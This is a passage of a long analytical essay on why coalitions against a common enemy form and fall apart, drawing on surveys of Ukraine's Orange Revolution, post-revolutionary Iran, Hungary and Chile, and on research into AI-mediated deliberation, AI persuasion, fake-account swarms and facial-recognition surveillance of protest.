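But the list includes only alliances that formed, so it can show that such cooperation is possible but not how often it happens. To estimate that, MIRI would have to start with serious threats and count the cases, such as that of Qin's rivals, where the threatened states failed to combine. Wohlforth and colleagues came closer to doing this, and their results are much less encouraging.

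A second difficulty is that in most of these cases the enemy had already attacked somebody before the alliance took its final shape. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until Germany invaded it in June 1941, and the United States entered the war only after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor. If MIRI is right about the danger, a coalition against superintelligence couldn't wait for a comparable attack, because there might be nobody left to form one. The closest precedents would be alliances that acted before a threat had done much harm, and the list includes few of those.

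MIRI accepts that the analogy is imperfect and that critics could reasonably say the threat isn't clear, external or possible to defeat. It replies that the threat should become clearer with time. The objection that the threat isn't external seems the most damaging. The Greeks faced a foreign invader, whereas American and Chinese companies are themselves trying to build more powerful AI. Members would have to restrain their own companies and give up something they want, while trusting the others to do the same. This makes the agreement look more like Barrett's treaties, in which each country gains by letting others make the sacrifice, unless governments become convinced that building superintelligence would be disastrous for the builder too. MIRI doesn't assume full agreement on this. In one future it finds plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident of the danger, and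 the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

The analogy with war suggests that deterrence may not be enough, a point that comparisons with arms control can miss. MIRI expects some companies and governments to find superintelligence too tempting for threats to deter them, so members would have to prevent anyone from building it by controlling chips and monitoring their use. MIRI notes that the Second World War took more than 40 per cent of American annual output at its peak, and expects a halt to need far less.

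However, MIRI writes that an agreement to halt could need to last for decades, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. By MIRI's dates, none of the seven alliances lasted more than about ten years. The longest, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, which MIRI describes as brief and uneasy, interrupted a civil war that resumed when the alliance ended.

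## Surveys and histories: what happens after a negative coalition wins

People who overthrow a ruler together often fall out once they have won, as wartime allies do. Ukraine's Orange Revolution helps show why, because pollsters questioned the participants almost at once. In November 2004 officials rigged a presidential election for Viktor Yanukovych, the candidate backed by the outgoing president, Leonid Kuchma. Up to a million people filled the centre of Kyiv in protest. The authorities had to hold a new vote, which the opposition's candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, won.

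In *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution* (2013), the political scientist Mark Beissinger used two surveys to find out who these protesters were. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology interviewed 2,044 adults in mid-December, before the new election. The Institute of Sociology at Ukraine's Academy of Sciences interviewed 1,801 the following March, asking 357 questions on subjects from NATO to drinking habits. Beissinger counted people as revolutionaries if they had protested and either voted or planned to vote for Yushchenko in the new election.

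By this measure, 13.6 per cent of adults were revolutionaries in the first survey and 18.6 per cent in the second, or between 4.9 and 6.7 million people. Some people may have claimed to be on the winning side only after it won. In March, 62 per cent of those who said they had voted claimed to have chosen Yushchenko, but his official share was 52 per cent.

### Three camps in one square

The revolutionaries agreed about Kuchma but about little else. On a scale from 1 to 10, 60 per cent rated him 1 and 93 per cent rated him 3 or less. Beissinger grouped 247 participants statistically by their pattern of answers to nine questions about the main political disputes of the day. This produced three camps, each with about a third of the participants.

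| Camp | Privatising large firms and land | Foreign policy | A multiparty system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-market nationalists | For | Towards the West and NATO | Strongly for |
| Anti-market nationalists | Against | Towards the West, mostly undecided about NATO | Sharply divided |
| Socialists | Against | Towards Russia, against NATO | Not in favour |

Only the first camp was close to the programme of Yushchenko's own party. Nearly half of the participants said their vote for him had depended on another politician's endorsement, most often Yulia Tymoshenko's. The crowd was a very large negative coalition, with much the same divisions as its leaders.

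Few participants were strongly committed to the democratic aims their leaders announced. In December, 40 per cent of them named defending "the values of a just, democratic society" as one of the two main reasons why people were protesting. In March, only 34 per cent said Ukraine needed a multiparty system, while 38 per cent said it didn't and the rest had no answer. Distrust of all political parties, which was common in Ukraine, explains some of this low support, but even among participants who thought some party could be trusted with power, only 42 per cent wanted a multiparty system.

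The researchers also asked about direct presidential rule, with a weaker parliament, to pull the country out of crisis. Only 11 per cent of the revolutionaries ruled this out under all circumstances, compared with 28 per cent of people who had opposed the revolution. Two months earlier, the revolutionaries had been protesting against a president who abused his power, but by March the president was from their own side. The question therefore came close to Rawls's test of whether people object to unchecked power or only to others having it. The answers suggest that many objected only to others having it, though people who had just won may have been unusually trusting.

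Culture joined the three camps. Ukrainian was the native language of 92 per cent of participants but only 31 per cent of the revolution's opponents. Half of the participants lived in Western Ukraine, which had 18 per cent of the population. With other characteristics held equal, a supporter's odds of protesting were about twice as high for native speakers of Ukrainian and about four times as high for Catholics, including Greek Catholics. The members of a coalition can therefore differ greatly on policy and still be quite alike in other ways. These ties probably made it easier for strangers in the square to trust one another, but they did little to attract people in the east and south, where 90 per cent of the revolution's opponents lived.

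Those opponents mostly stayed at home. Orange protesters outnumbered protesters on the other side by nearly nine to one in the March survey and nearly four to one in the December one, although the country was much more evenly split. Kuchma was unpopular even with people who voted for his candidate, so few of them were willing to protest in the cold for him.

The winners began to quarrel over power and property within months, as Beissinger recounts in *Mechanisms of Maidan*. Yushchenko made Tymoshenko prime minister in February 2005 and dismissed her that September. The following summer Oleksandr Moroz, the Socialist leader, whose endorsement had also mattered, changed sides, and Yanukovych became prime minister. In 2010 Yanukovych won the presidency in an election that observers considered fair.

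His victory shows that a coalition can collapse without democracy collapsing at the same time. Ukraine held several competitive elections while the Orange leaders fought each other. Yanukovych then began concentrating power, and a second uprising removed him in 2014. Beissinger warned at the time that the new coalition would be just as quarrelsome, and three of the five parties in the next government had left it by early 2016. But voters were still able to vote the president out in 2019.

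### What urban revolutions change

Ukraine's experience was fairly typical. Beissinger calls such events urban civic revolutions, in which people try to overthrow an abusive government by massing in the centre of a city. In *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time* (2022), an interview about the book *The Revolutionary City*, Beissinger describes a dataset of 345 revolutionary episodes since 1900. Three-quarters of the urban episodes before 1985 were armed, while three-quarters of those since then have been unarmed. Urban civic revolutions have also become the most common kind since then, making up about two-fifths of all episodes.

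Urban civic revolutions succeed unusually often, and Beissinger attributes this partly to their minimal demands. Organisers who need hundreds of thousands of people within days can't be selective, so they ask only for the ruler to go. The Philippine revolution of 1986 took four days, and the main protests in Kyiv in 2004 took 17. The Chinese Communists, by contrast, fought for over two decades, which gave them time to choose their members and teach them what to believe.

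The speed that helps these movements win also leaves them poorly prepared to govern. According to Beissinger, political freedom and government accountability are, on average, higher after a successful urban civic revolution than before it. But both remain below the average for electoral democracies, and freedom tends to decline again over time. The new governments are also less stable and shorter-lived than those produced by other revolutions.

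After a successful uprising, corruption stays close to its previous level and to the level in countries where a similar uprising failed. The second comparison is more informative because it suggests that winning made little difference to one of the grievances that had brought people into the streets. The revolutionaries take over the old state with its officials and their private arrangements still in place, and a divided coalition struggles to replace them.

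*Explaining Divergent Revolutionary Coalitions* (Beissinger, Jamal and Mazur, 2015) compares the people who protested in Egypt and Tunisia during the Arab uprisings of 2011, using surveys from later that year.

| | Egypt | Tunisia |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 1,220 | 1,196 |
| Said they had taken part | 8% | 16% |
| *Reasons participants gave for the protests (up to two each)* | | |
| The economy | 67% | 77% |
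| Corruption | 56% | 60% |
| Civil and political freedom | 29% | 50% |
| *Participants in middle-class occupations* | 55% | 30% |

Interviewers asked why citizens in general had protested, so the answers may differ from participants' own motives. The Egyptian sample also included only 98 participants, and the Tunisian one about 190. Still, people in both countries mentioned the economy much more often than freedom, even though foreign journalists widely described the revolts as struggles for democracy.

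Tunisia's coalition was more diverse by class than Egypt's, with many workers, students and unemployed people, yet Tunisia's democracy lasted about ten years and Egypt's about one. This counts against the idea that a broader coalition must fail sooner, but two countries are too few to settle the question, and Beissinger and colleagues did not try to explain the outcomes.

Berman (2014), in *Revolutionary Coalition Fragmentation and Post-Revolutionary Protest*, observed that the main conflict in Tunisia after the revolution was also between factions of the winning coalition, not between revolutionaries and supporters of the old regime. In January 2014 the Islamist party Ennahda, which led the government, gave way to a cabinet of technocrats after months of talks that the trade unions had helped to arrange. In Egypt, by contrast, the Muslim Brotherhood's candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidency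 in 2012 and decided that he could rule without the secular groups that had protested alongside the Brotherhood. A year later many supporters of those groups joined huge demonstrations against him, and the army seized power.

### When the old regime comes back

In Democracy Paradox's *Killian Clarke Warns Counterrevolution is a Threat to Nascent Democracies* (2025), the political scientist Killian Clarke recalls interviewing many of the Egyptians who had called for the army to step in. Some wanted military rule. Others had backed the 2011 revolution and hoped to repeat it without the Brotherhood. They expected the generals to hand over power as before, and when Clarke pressed them, they admitted that this had been naive.

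*Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* (Clarke, 2023) counts attempts to restore some version of the old regime by coup, invasion, rebellion or mass protest in the ten years after each of 123 successful revolutions since 1900. Of the 98 attempts, which were spread over 65 of the revolutions, 22 succeeded. The clearest difference was between new governments that had their own armed force and those that didn't.

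| New government | Revolutions | Reversed by a counter-revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Had its own armed force | 63 | 5 (8%) |
| Had none | 60 | 17 (28%) |

Counter-revolutionaries challenged new governments that had their own army about as often as those that did not, but their chance of success was close to 50 per cent after revolutions with very few deaths and about 10 per cent after the bloodiest ones. An unarmed revolution usually leaves the old ruler's army intact, with its weapons and commanders.

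With only 22 successes, a few unusual cases could shift these percentages, and whatever made a revolution violent may also have affected what came later. Clarke tried to allow for this by comparing two revolutions in the same country. In 1933 a coalition of Cuban students, unions and opposition parties forced out the dictator Gerardo Machado with strikes and demonstrations. The coalition split almost immediately, and Fulgencio Batista, a sergeant who had taken control of Machado's army, brought down the new government after about a hundred days. In 1959 Fidel Castro's rebels overthrew Batista with an army of their own and then used it to defeat at least three counter-revolutions, including the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs.

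An unarmed movement can use mass protest in place of an army to defend its victory, but it loses that protection if its coalition breaks up. CDDRL's *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions*, a summary of a talk by Clarke, describes how Venezuela's new leaders responded to an attempted military coup in 1958 by calling hundreds of thousands of people back into the streets, and the generals retreated. In Egypt, Morsi discouraged protest once in office, and when people did return to the streets, most were protesting against him.

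Clarke's figures measure only one kind of failure, counter-revolution. Yanukovych doesn't count as a counter-revolutionary because he came back through elections. Castro counts as a success because his revolution survived, although he ruled for nearly half a century and excluded many of the people who had opposed Batista with him. An armed force loyal to the revolution keeps the old rulers out, but it also gives whoever commands it a way to remove the rest of the winning coalition.

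### Iran, 1978–81

Iran's opposition united in 1978 around the demand that the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, must go. Liberals, Marxists, merchants, striking oil workers and the followers of an exiled cleric, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, could all support it. That November Karim Sanjabi, the leader of the liberal National Front, met Khomeini near Paris and issued a short three-point declaration. It called the monarchy illegitimate, ruled out any compromise with it, and promised a referendum on a new system based on Islam, democracy and independence.

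They left open what would happen if Islam and democracy conflicted, and who would decide. The old government fell in February 1979. At the end of March, voters could answer only yes or no to an "Islamic Republic" that still had no constitution, and officially 98 per cent said yes. The first published draft gave the clergy no supreme office. An assembly dominated by Khomeini's supporters then rewrote the draft to place a religious leader above the elected president and parliament, and Khomeini became that leader.

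His followers were far better organised than anyone else. They could use mosques all over the country to hold meetings and pass on instructions, and they soon added neighbourhood committees, revolutionary courts and a political party. They also founded the Revolutionary Guards, an armed force separate from the Shah's army. Clarke pointed out in the Democracy Paradox interview that they started building the Guards before the war with Iraq, which began in 1980 and made the force much stronger.

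Khomeini's partners lost their places one after another. The liberal prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, resigned in November 1979 after militants seized the American embassy and Khomeini supported them. Abolhassan Banisadr, elected president by a huge margin, tried to limit the power of the clerics' party. Parliament impeached him in June 1981 and Khomeini dismissed him. The Guards then crushed the People's Mojahedin, a movement that mixed Islam with Marxism and had fought the Shah. The courts executed thousands of opponents over the next few years. The communist Tudeh party had supported Khomeini against the others, but the government arrested the party's leaders in 1983.

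According to Clarke, one member of a broad coalition rarely builds an armed force so quickly after a victory and uses it to take over. Revolutionary armies usually grow during the fighting that brings them to power. Machines that could replace soldiers might make such takeovers more common.

### Hungary, 1945–49

Long before voters removed Viktor Orbán, Hungary had a coalition whose opponents were removed by the Soviet army. In the winter of 1944–45, Soviet troops drove out the Germans and their Hungarian allies, the fascist Arrow Cross. The Communists, the Social Democrats, the National Peasant Party and the Smallholders, a large party of farmers and the middle class, formed a front to replace them. They wanted to end the alliance with Germany, punish war criminals and divide the great estates among the peasants. This was already more than a minimal platform, and the provisional government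 carried out the land reform within months.

The parties had not settled how much of the economy would stay in private hands, or whether the winner of an election could govern. The second question became urgent in November 1945, when the Smallholders won 57 per cent of the vote and the Communists 17. Under Soviet pressure, the parties had agreed beforehand to continue the coalition whatever the result. A Smallholder became prime minister, but the Communists got the interior ministry, which ran the police.

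The Communists won less than a third as many votes as the Smallholders, but they were the strongest member of the coalition because they controlled the police and the occupying army was friendly to them. They removed their partners piece by piece, a method that became known as salami tactics.

| Date | Who lost their place | How |
|---|---|---|
| March 1946 | About 20 Smallholder members of parliament | The three smaller parties demanded their expulsion, and the Smallholders' leaders gave in |
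| February 1947 | Béla Kovács, the Smallholders' general secretary | Soviet forces arrested him after parliament refused to lift his immunity |
| May 1947 | Ferenc Nagy, the Smallholder prime minister | He resigned under threat while abroad |
| June 1948 | The Social Democrats as a separate party | The Communists absorbed the party after its leaders had expelled members who objected |
| May 1949 | Every remaining rival | Voters could choose only a single list of candidates |

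The Hungarian Communists never won a free election. Even in August 1947, when they used thousands of fraudulent absentee ballots, they got only 22 per cent of the vote. By the end of 1949 their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, ruled a one-party state.

The Social Democrats had helped cut off the first slice and were later cut off themselves. In the model of members expelling one another, a partner who expects to be next refuses to help, and some Social Democrats did expect it. Others believed cooperation would protect them, and each demand was small enough for people to hope it would be the last. But even a united refusal might have failed, since none of the other parties could have defeated the Soviet army.

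### Chile from 1988

General Augusto Pinochet had ruled Chile since the coup of 1973. His own constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should have eight more years as president. More than a dozen parties formed an alliance, the Concertación, to campaign for a "No". The two main groups, the Christian Democrats and the Socialists, had good reason to hate each other. The Christian Democrats had fought the Socialist president Salvador Allende, and many of their leaders had at first accepted the coup that overthrew him. On 5 October, "No" won by about 56 per cent to 44. The head of the air force told reporters that night that "No" had won, before the government admitted it, which made it harder for Pinochet to dispute the result.

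A "No" to Pinochet did not settle who would be president, what would happen to officers who had tortured and killed people, or how much of his free-market economy to keep. Unlike Khomeini's partners, the Chilean parties answered some of these questions before they took office. In 1989 they agreed on a common programme and a single presidential candidate, the Christian Democrat Patricio Aylwin. They also negotiated constitutional changes with the outgoing government and the moderate right, and voters approved them.

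The Christian Democrats were the largest party in the alliance but couldn't win without the others. No member had an armed force. The army was still the best-organised body in the country, and Pinochet commanded it until 1998.

The alliance itself held the presidency for twenty years. Aylwin took office in March 1990, and another Christian Democrat, Eduardo Frei, succeeded him. In 1999 the Christian Democrats' candidate lost an open primary to the Socialist Ricardo Lagos, and the party accepted the result. Lagos and then Michelle Bachelet, also a Socialist, each served a full term. In 2010 the alliance lost an election to the right and handed over power.

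### What did Chile have that the others lacked?

The Chilean parties had both a programme and rules for sharing posts. When a minister came from one party, the deputy usually came from another, so the parties could monitor each other. Pinochet's electoral system gave them a further reason to stay together. Every district elected two members of parliament, and a list could win both seats only with twice the votes of its nearest rival. The parties therefore had to bargain before each election over which two of them would run candidates in each district.

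Other constraints from the old regime limited what the winners could do to anyone, including each other. Unelected senators and special-majority requirements protected much of Pinochet's system, and the army was watching the new government. A Christian Democrat who distrusted the Socialists could be fairly sure that they were unable to nationalise the economy.

| | Iran | Hungary | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
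| Programme before taking power | Three short points | Yes, including land reform | Yes |
| Agreement to share posts | No lasting one | Yes | Yes |
| Strongest armed force | One member built its own | One member ran the police, and its foreign patron occupied the country | The former dictator kept command of the army |
| Who ended with power | Khomeini and his followers | The Communists | The alliance, until it lost an election |

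Hungary suggests that a written programme and a fair division of posts are not enough. Its parties had both, but one of the posts was the interior ministry. Ukraine's Orange leaders also agreed before the election that Tymoshenko would become prime minister, and the arrangement lasted seven months. Control of armed force is the difference that best fits the histories of Iran, Hungary and Chile. In Iran and Hungary, one member of the coalition could use force against its partners, while in Chile none could.

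But the three cases can't establish this. They were chosen for their very different endings, and they differ in many other ways too. Chile had decades of competitive elections before 1973, and its party leaders had seen what their earlier feuds led to. Its economy grew quickly through most of the 1990s, which made it easier to keep everyone satisfied. Pinochet also stayed in the military for most of the first decade, so the parties still had a common enemy. Any of these might explain the alliance's survival just as well as its rules do. Chile's change of government also came through a vote that Pinochet himself had scheduled, and Clarke argues that negotiated transitions work differently from revolutions.

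In 1958, Venezuela's three main parties signed a pact to respect the coming election, govern together and follow a common minimum programme, and the country's democracy lasted four decades. This supports the view that agreements matter, but a proper test would also have to include the pacts that failed, including Hungary's.

Pacts can also exclude people. The Kellogg Institute's *Democracy Paradox Podcast* page summarises Clarke's warning about "collusive power sharing", in which the winners protect their new democracy by limiting competition. Venezuela's pact left out the Communists, who had helped bring down the dictator. In Chile the electoral system kept the Communists out of Congress until the 2009 election, and the alliance left most of Pinochet's constitution in force. When enormous protests broke out in 2019, a new constitution was one of the main demands. The rules that stopped any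 one partner from taking over also made it hard for voters to change much.

Even so, Iran shows that a coalition with a minimal platform can remove a ruler and still allow a new concentration of power. The three points of November 1978 helped unite people against the Shah but put no limit on Khomeini, who replaced him. Sanjabi could have asked for a fourth point barring members of the alliance from keeping their own armed forces once the Shah had gone. Khomeini might well have refused, but the liberals would then have learned something about him while the Shah's army was still standing and they could still choose whom to support.

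## Trials and records of AI: does it help people combine or keep them apart?

To add a fourth point to his declaration, Sanjabi would have needed wording that Khomeini might sign. AI systems can now draft such wording in seconds. They can also argue with people one at a time, run fake accounts that look like a crowd, and recognize protesters' faces on a station platform. The same technology could therefore help an alliance form or help a ruler prevent one.

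### How a machine drafts a common statement

The best-known trial that suggests AI can help people combine is of the Habermas Machine. Researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

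The system works like a mediator who visits each party privately. In a typical session, five people each spent five minutes writing their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings as if the five had voted. The group then ranked the drafts that did best in this simulated vote and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised drafts, and the group voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

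The rule for combining the rankings affects how much the final statement contains. Suppose the machine has three drafts for the groups fighting the casino and uses the earlier scores to predict their reactions perfectly.

| Draft | Churches | Unions | Shopkeepers | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No casino | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| No casino, and close shops on Sundays | 15 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| No casino, and raise the minimum wage | 10 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

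A ranked-choice rule like the Habermas Machine's would pick Sunday closing, because two of the three groups prefer it to either alternative. A rule based only on the least satisfied group's approval would pick plain "no casino", the minimal shared platform. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine used several ways of combining people's predicted approval, from weighting everyone equally to counting only the most dissenting participant. Whoever sets the rule can therefore make an alliance's platform longer or shorter without changing anyone's opinions.

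The 2024 trial compared the machine with people by putting a human mediator in each of 75 groups and promising the mediator a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so an experienced negotiator might have beaten the machine.

The groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so an even split scored 0 and unanimity 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But groups seem to have converged about as much when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, so the method may have mattered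 more than the AI.

Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and the AI's first statements gave their views about that much weight. After participants criticised those statements, the revised versions gave minority views 36 per cent of the weight. In a separate assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, including asylum and prisons, but not on Brexit, which people had been arguing about for years.

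As evidence about coalitions, the trial's main weakness is that participants didn't have to do anything afterwards. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. The trial didn't test whether they would turn up, pay for posters and refuse bribes, as an alliance needs its members to do.

Critics have also questioned the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's 2025 argument that a machine built to maximise agreement rests on a misreading of Habermas, who didn't think discussion should be organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández objected that the training data and the voting rule both contain hidden judgements about what deliberation is for. These objections apply more strongly to a parliament or a citizens' assembly, where airing a disagreement may be worthwhile in itself, than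 to groups that already want a joint demand and can't find the words. Public acceptance is another difficulty. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the trial with a less encouraging survey of 1,850 Germans about using AI in deliberation, but the respondents judged the idea without seeing what a system could produce.

### Letting the machines do the talking

An AI mediator can read a thousand opinions at once, but each participant still has to write one, read the drafts and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the bottleneck and explores giving each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf.

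AI representatives might agree too easily, however. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle, using one AI agent for each participant and starting it from that person's original answer. In the closest comparisons, the agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their agreement did not indicate whether they were right. An alliance that let such agents negotiate could end up with a platform that its members had never accepted. The gap may be a different size in political disputes, which, unlike logic puzzles, often have no correct answer.

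AI can also make people more willing to accept a decision they dislike, which every lasting coalition needs. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a tool that interviews people about their experience of a policy and displays those experiences next to the predicted level of support. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who explored the display considered the process more legitimate and trusted it more. A church that loses a vote inside the alliance might stay for the same reason, though survey answers are weak evidence that a member would stay in a coalition for years.

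### From a shared statement to a growing coalition

The Habermas Machine starts with a fixed group, whereas *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) studies how a mediator could build a majority from people who begin separately. The model places every proposal in a space where similar proposals lie close together. Each person has an ideal point and, in the simplest version, accepts any proposal closer to it than the status quo is. The mediator repeatedly picks two coalitions and suggests a point between them, nearer to the larger one. Those who accept form a new coalition around that point, and the process stops once one coalition contains a majority.

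The five groups bargaining over the fairground can illustrate this. The council will build on 60 per cent of the land, and three groups make a majority.

| Mediator's suggestion | Neighbours (ideal 20) | Churches (ideal 40) | Unions (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, to the neighbours and churches | Accept | Accept | Not asked |
| 37, to those two and the unions | Accept | Accept | Refuse, because 60 is closer to 50 |
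| 41, to the same three | Accept | Accept | Accept |

After the unions refuse 37, the other two groups agree on it anyway, which raises the next average enough for the unions to join. The groups' ideals haven't changed. The mediator has found a figure that all three could have accepted from the start. If the alliance can't win without the shopkeepers, no mediator can help, because no figure is acceptable to everyone.

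Finding such a point is harder when the proposals are sentences. Briman and colleagues used software that converts each sentence into 512 numbers, so a computer can measure how far apart two sentences are. For each merger, a language model wrote ten sentences combining the two coalitions' positions, and the mediator chose the one closest to the weighted average. In simulations about global warming, the best version of the mediator took about five rounds to reach a majority. With only one combined sentence per merger, it took 7.5 rounds, and with random sentences it took 42.

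In some simulations, no coalition reached a majority even after 10,000 rounds. This happened when people strictly followed their own preferences and a coalition let members leave for a new one only if enough of its members approved. When members sometimes accepted a proposal slightly worse for them than the status quo, a majority always formed. Groups that restrict leaving and refuse to compromise can therefore get stuck even when a mediator keeps making proposals.

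But these people were simulated, and a language model had written their opinions in sentences of at most 15 words. The mediator had access to everyone's true position, and nobody lied to get a better deal. In a real negotiation, the shopkeepers would have good reason to exaggerate.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a case outside the laboratory, involving Israeli and Palestinian peace activists between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online discussions. Each group listed acts it would not accept from the others and acts it would rule out for itself. The lists partly matched, and seeing this helped restore some trust before about 120 people joined a common discussion. The organisers ranked each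 statement by its approval in the group that liked it least, and a language model turned the highest-ranked ones into clear demands.

The result was a letter to world leaders with five demands, each supported by at least 90 per cent of every group. The first was for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. Another was for a fund to lay the foundations of "a comprehensive long-term solution", but the activists did not say what that solution would be. This minimal shared platform left out most of what the two peoples were fighting over. The participants had already chosen to work for peace, and there was no comparison group without AI, so they might have produced a similar letter with a good human chair.

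### Persuading people one at a time

An opponent who wants to break up an alliance can talk to its members separately, as the casino company might with the shopkeepers. Until recently, this took a lot of skilled staff. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated the policy again.

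| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a chat about something neutral |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, had weeks to prepare and could win £1,000, but none did better than the average AI. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI seems to win by making more checkable claims, about 37 in a conversation compared with about 12 when slowed down. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants were bad at noticing false ones.

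An earlier set of experiments suggests that the power to persuade people with AI need not belong to whoever owns the largest models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Special training raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

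Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect on the same participants fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This is somewhat reassuring for a government facing a slow propaganda campaign, but less so for an alliance just before a vote, because its opponent needs the effect to last only a few days.

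Reaching people is probably a bigger obstacle than persuading them. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to have them. Suppose, generously, that one in five of an alliance's voters would leave it after such a conversation. Malaysia's opposition would have lost its majority in 2018 if about 7 per cent of its voters had deserted, so the ruling coalition would have needed 35 per cent of them to have the conversation. People may also be able to learn to resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a small amount of instruction helps.

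None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk someone out of an alliance, which might be easier than changing their views on policy. In the Malaysian survey, a single piece of news about who would lead the government put off many of Bersatu's supporters. Anyone who can send a text message could use similar news to threaten an alliance with this weakness.

Persuasion can also help people act together. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people in the UK to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The increase came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, while changes of opinion came mainly from people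 who didn't. Movements often fail because sympathisers stay at home, so the effect on sympathisers may be the most useful finding for a coalition's organisers. But signing a petition carries very little risk, and people who sign one may not be willing to face riot police.

### Fake crowds

People decide whether to join a protest partly by looking at how many others have joined, and fake accounts can distort that count. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that one operator could run thousands of AI agents that keep consistent identities for months, coordinate with each other and vary what they write so that detection software doesn't recognise them as copies.

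Such a swarm could work against an alliance by faking agreement, so that the ruler's opponents think everybody else supports him and keep quiet. It could also fake disagreement, by telling churchgoers that the unions despise them and union members that the churches have already made a deal. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to be capable of both, and say these harms depend on how platforms, media and governments respond.

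During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large operation on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation may also have aimed to spread distrust, and that AI removes some of its limits, such as the time people needed to write posts and learn which ones worked. Both points are reasonable, but neither is evidence that operations using AI succeed.

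Political operators have adopted AI. Deepfakes and invented news outlets appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. They also note that each political message tends to have a modest effect, and that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A campaign can therefore spend heavily on AI-made advertising and change very little if its intended audience scrolls past.

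Fake online crowds may do more damage once people know about them. A ruler can dismiss a genuine movement as bots, and a citizen who sees ten thousand angry posts can no longer tell whether ten thousand people are angry. That would make online protest a weaker signal and a crowd in a square a more valuable one, because it is much harder to fake. But rulers can use cameras to identify the people who gather there.

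### Cameras and protest

China provides the best statistical evidence on this question. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts (figures from ScienceBlog). Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and places where they had bought more had less unrest later.

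Governments tend to install cameras where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make the cameras look useless or even harmful. The study avoided this problem by using differences in the weather, since more people protest on fine days. In places that had invested heavily in the technology, good weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The purchases also helped the companies innovate, so a government that buys the technology to suppress protests can end up with better tools.

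This is good evidence that surveillance discourages local protest, but it doesn't establish how much a government could rely on it in a crisis. The records of unrest come from news reports, which officials can censor. A city that buys cameras may also be improving its police in other ways. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper, about as minimal as a platform can be. The cameras hadn't deterred them, though the police tracked down and detained some of them afterwards. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

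*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, the UK, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. Moscow's metro introduced one of them, Sfera, so that passengers could pay with their faces. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Many past protesters also reported that the police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when nobody had yet demonstrated.

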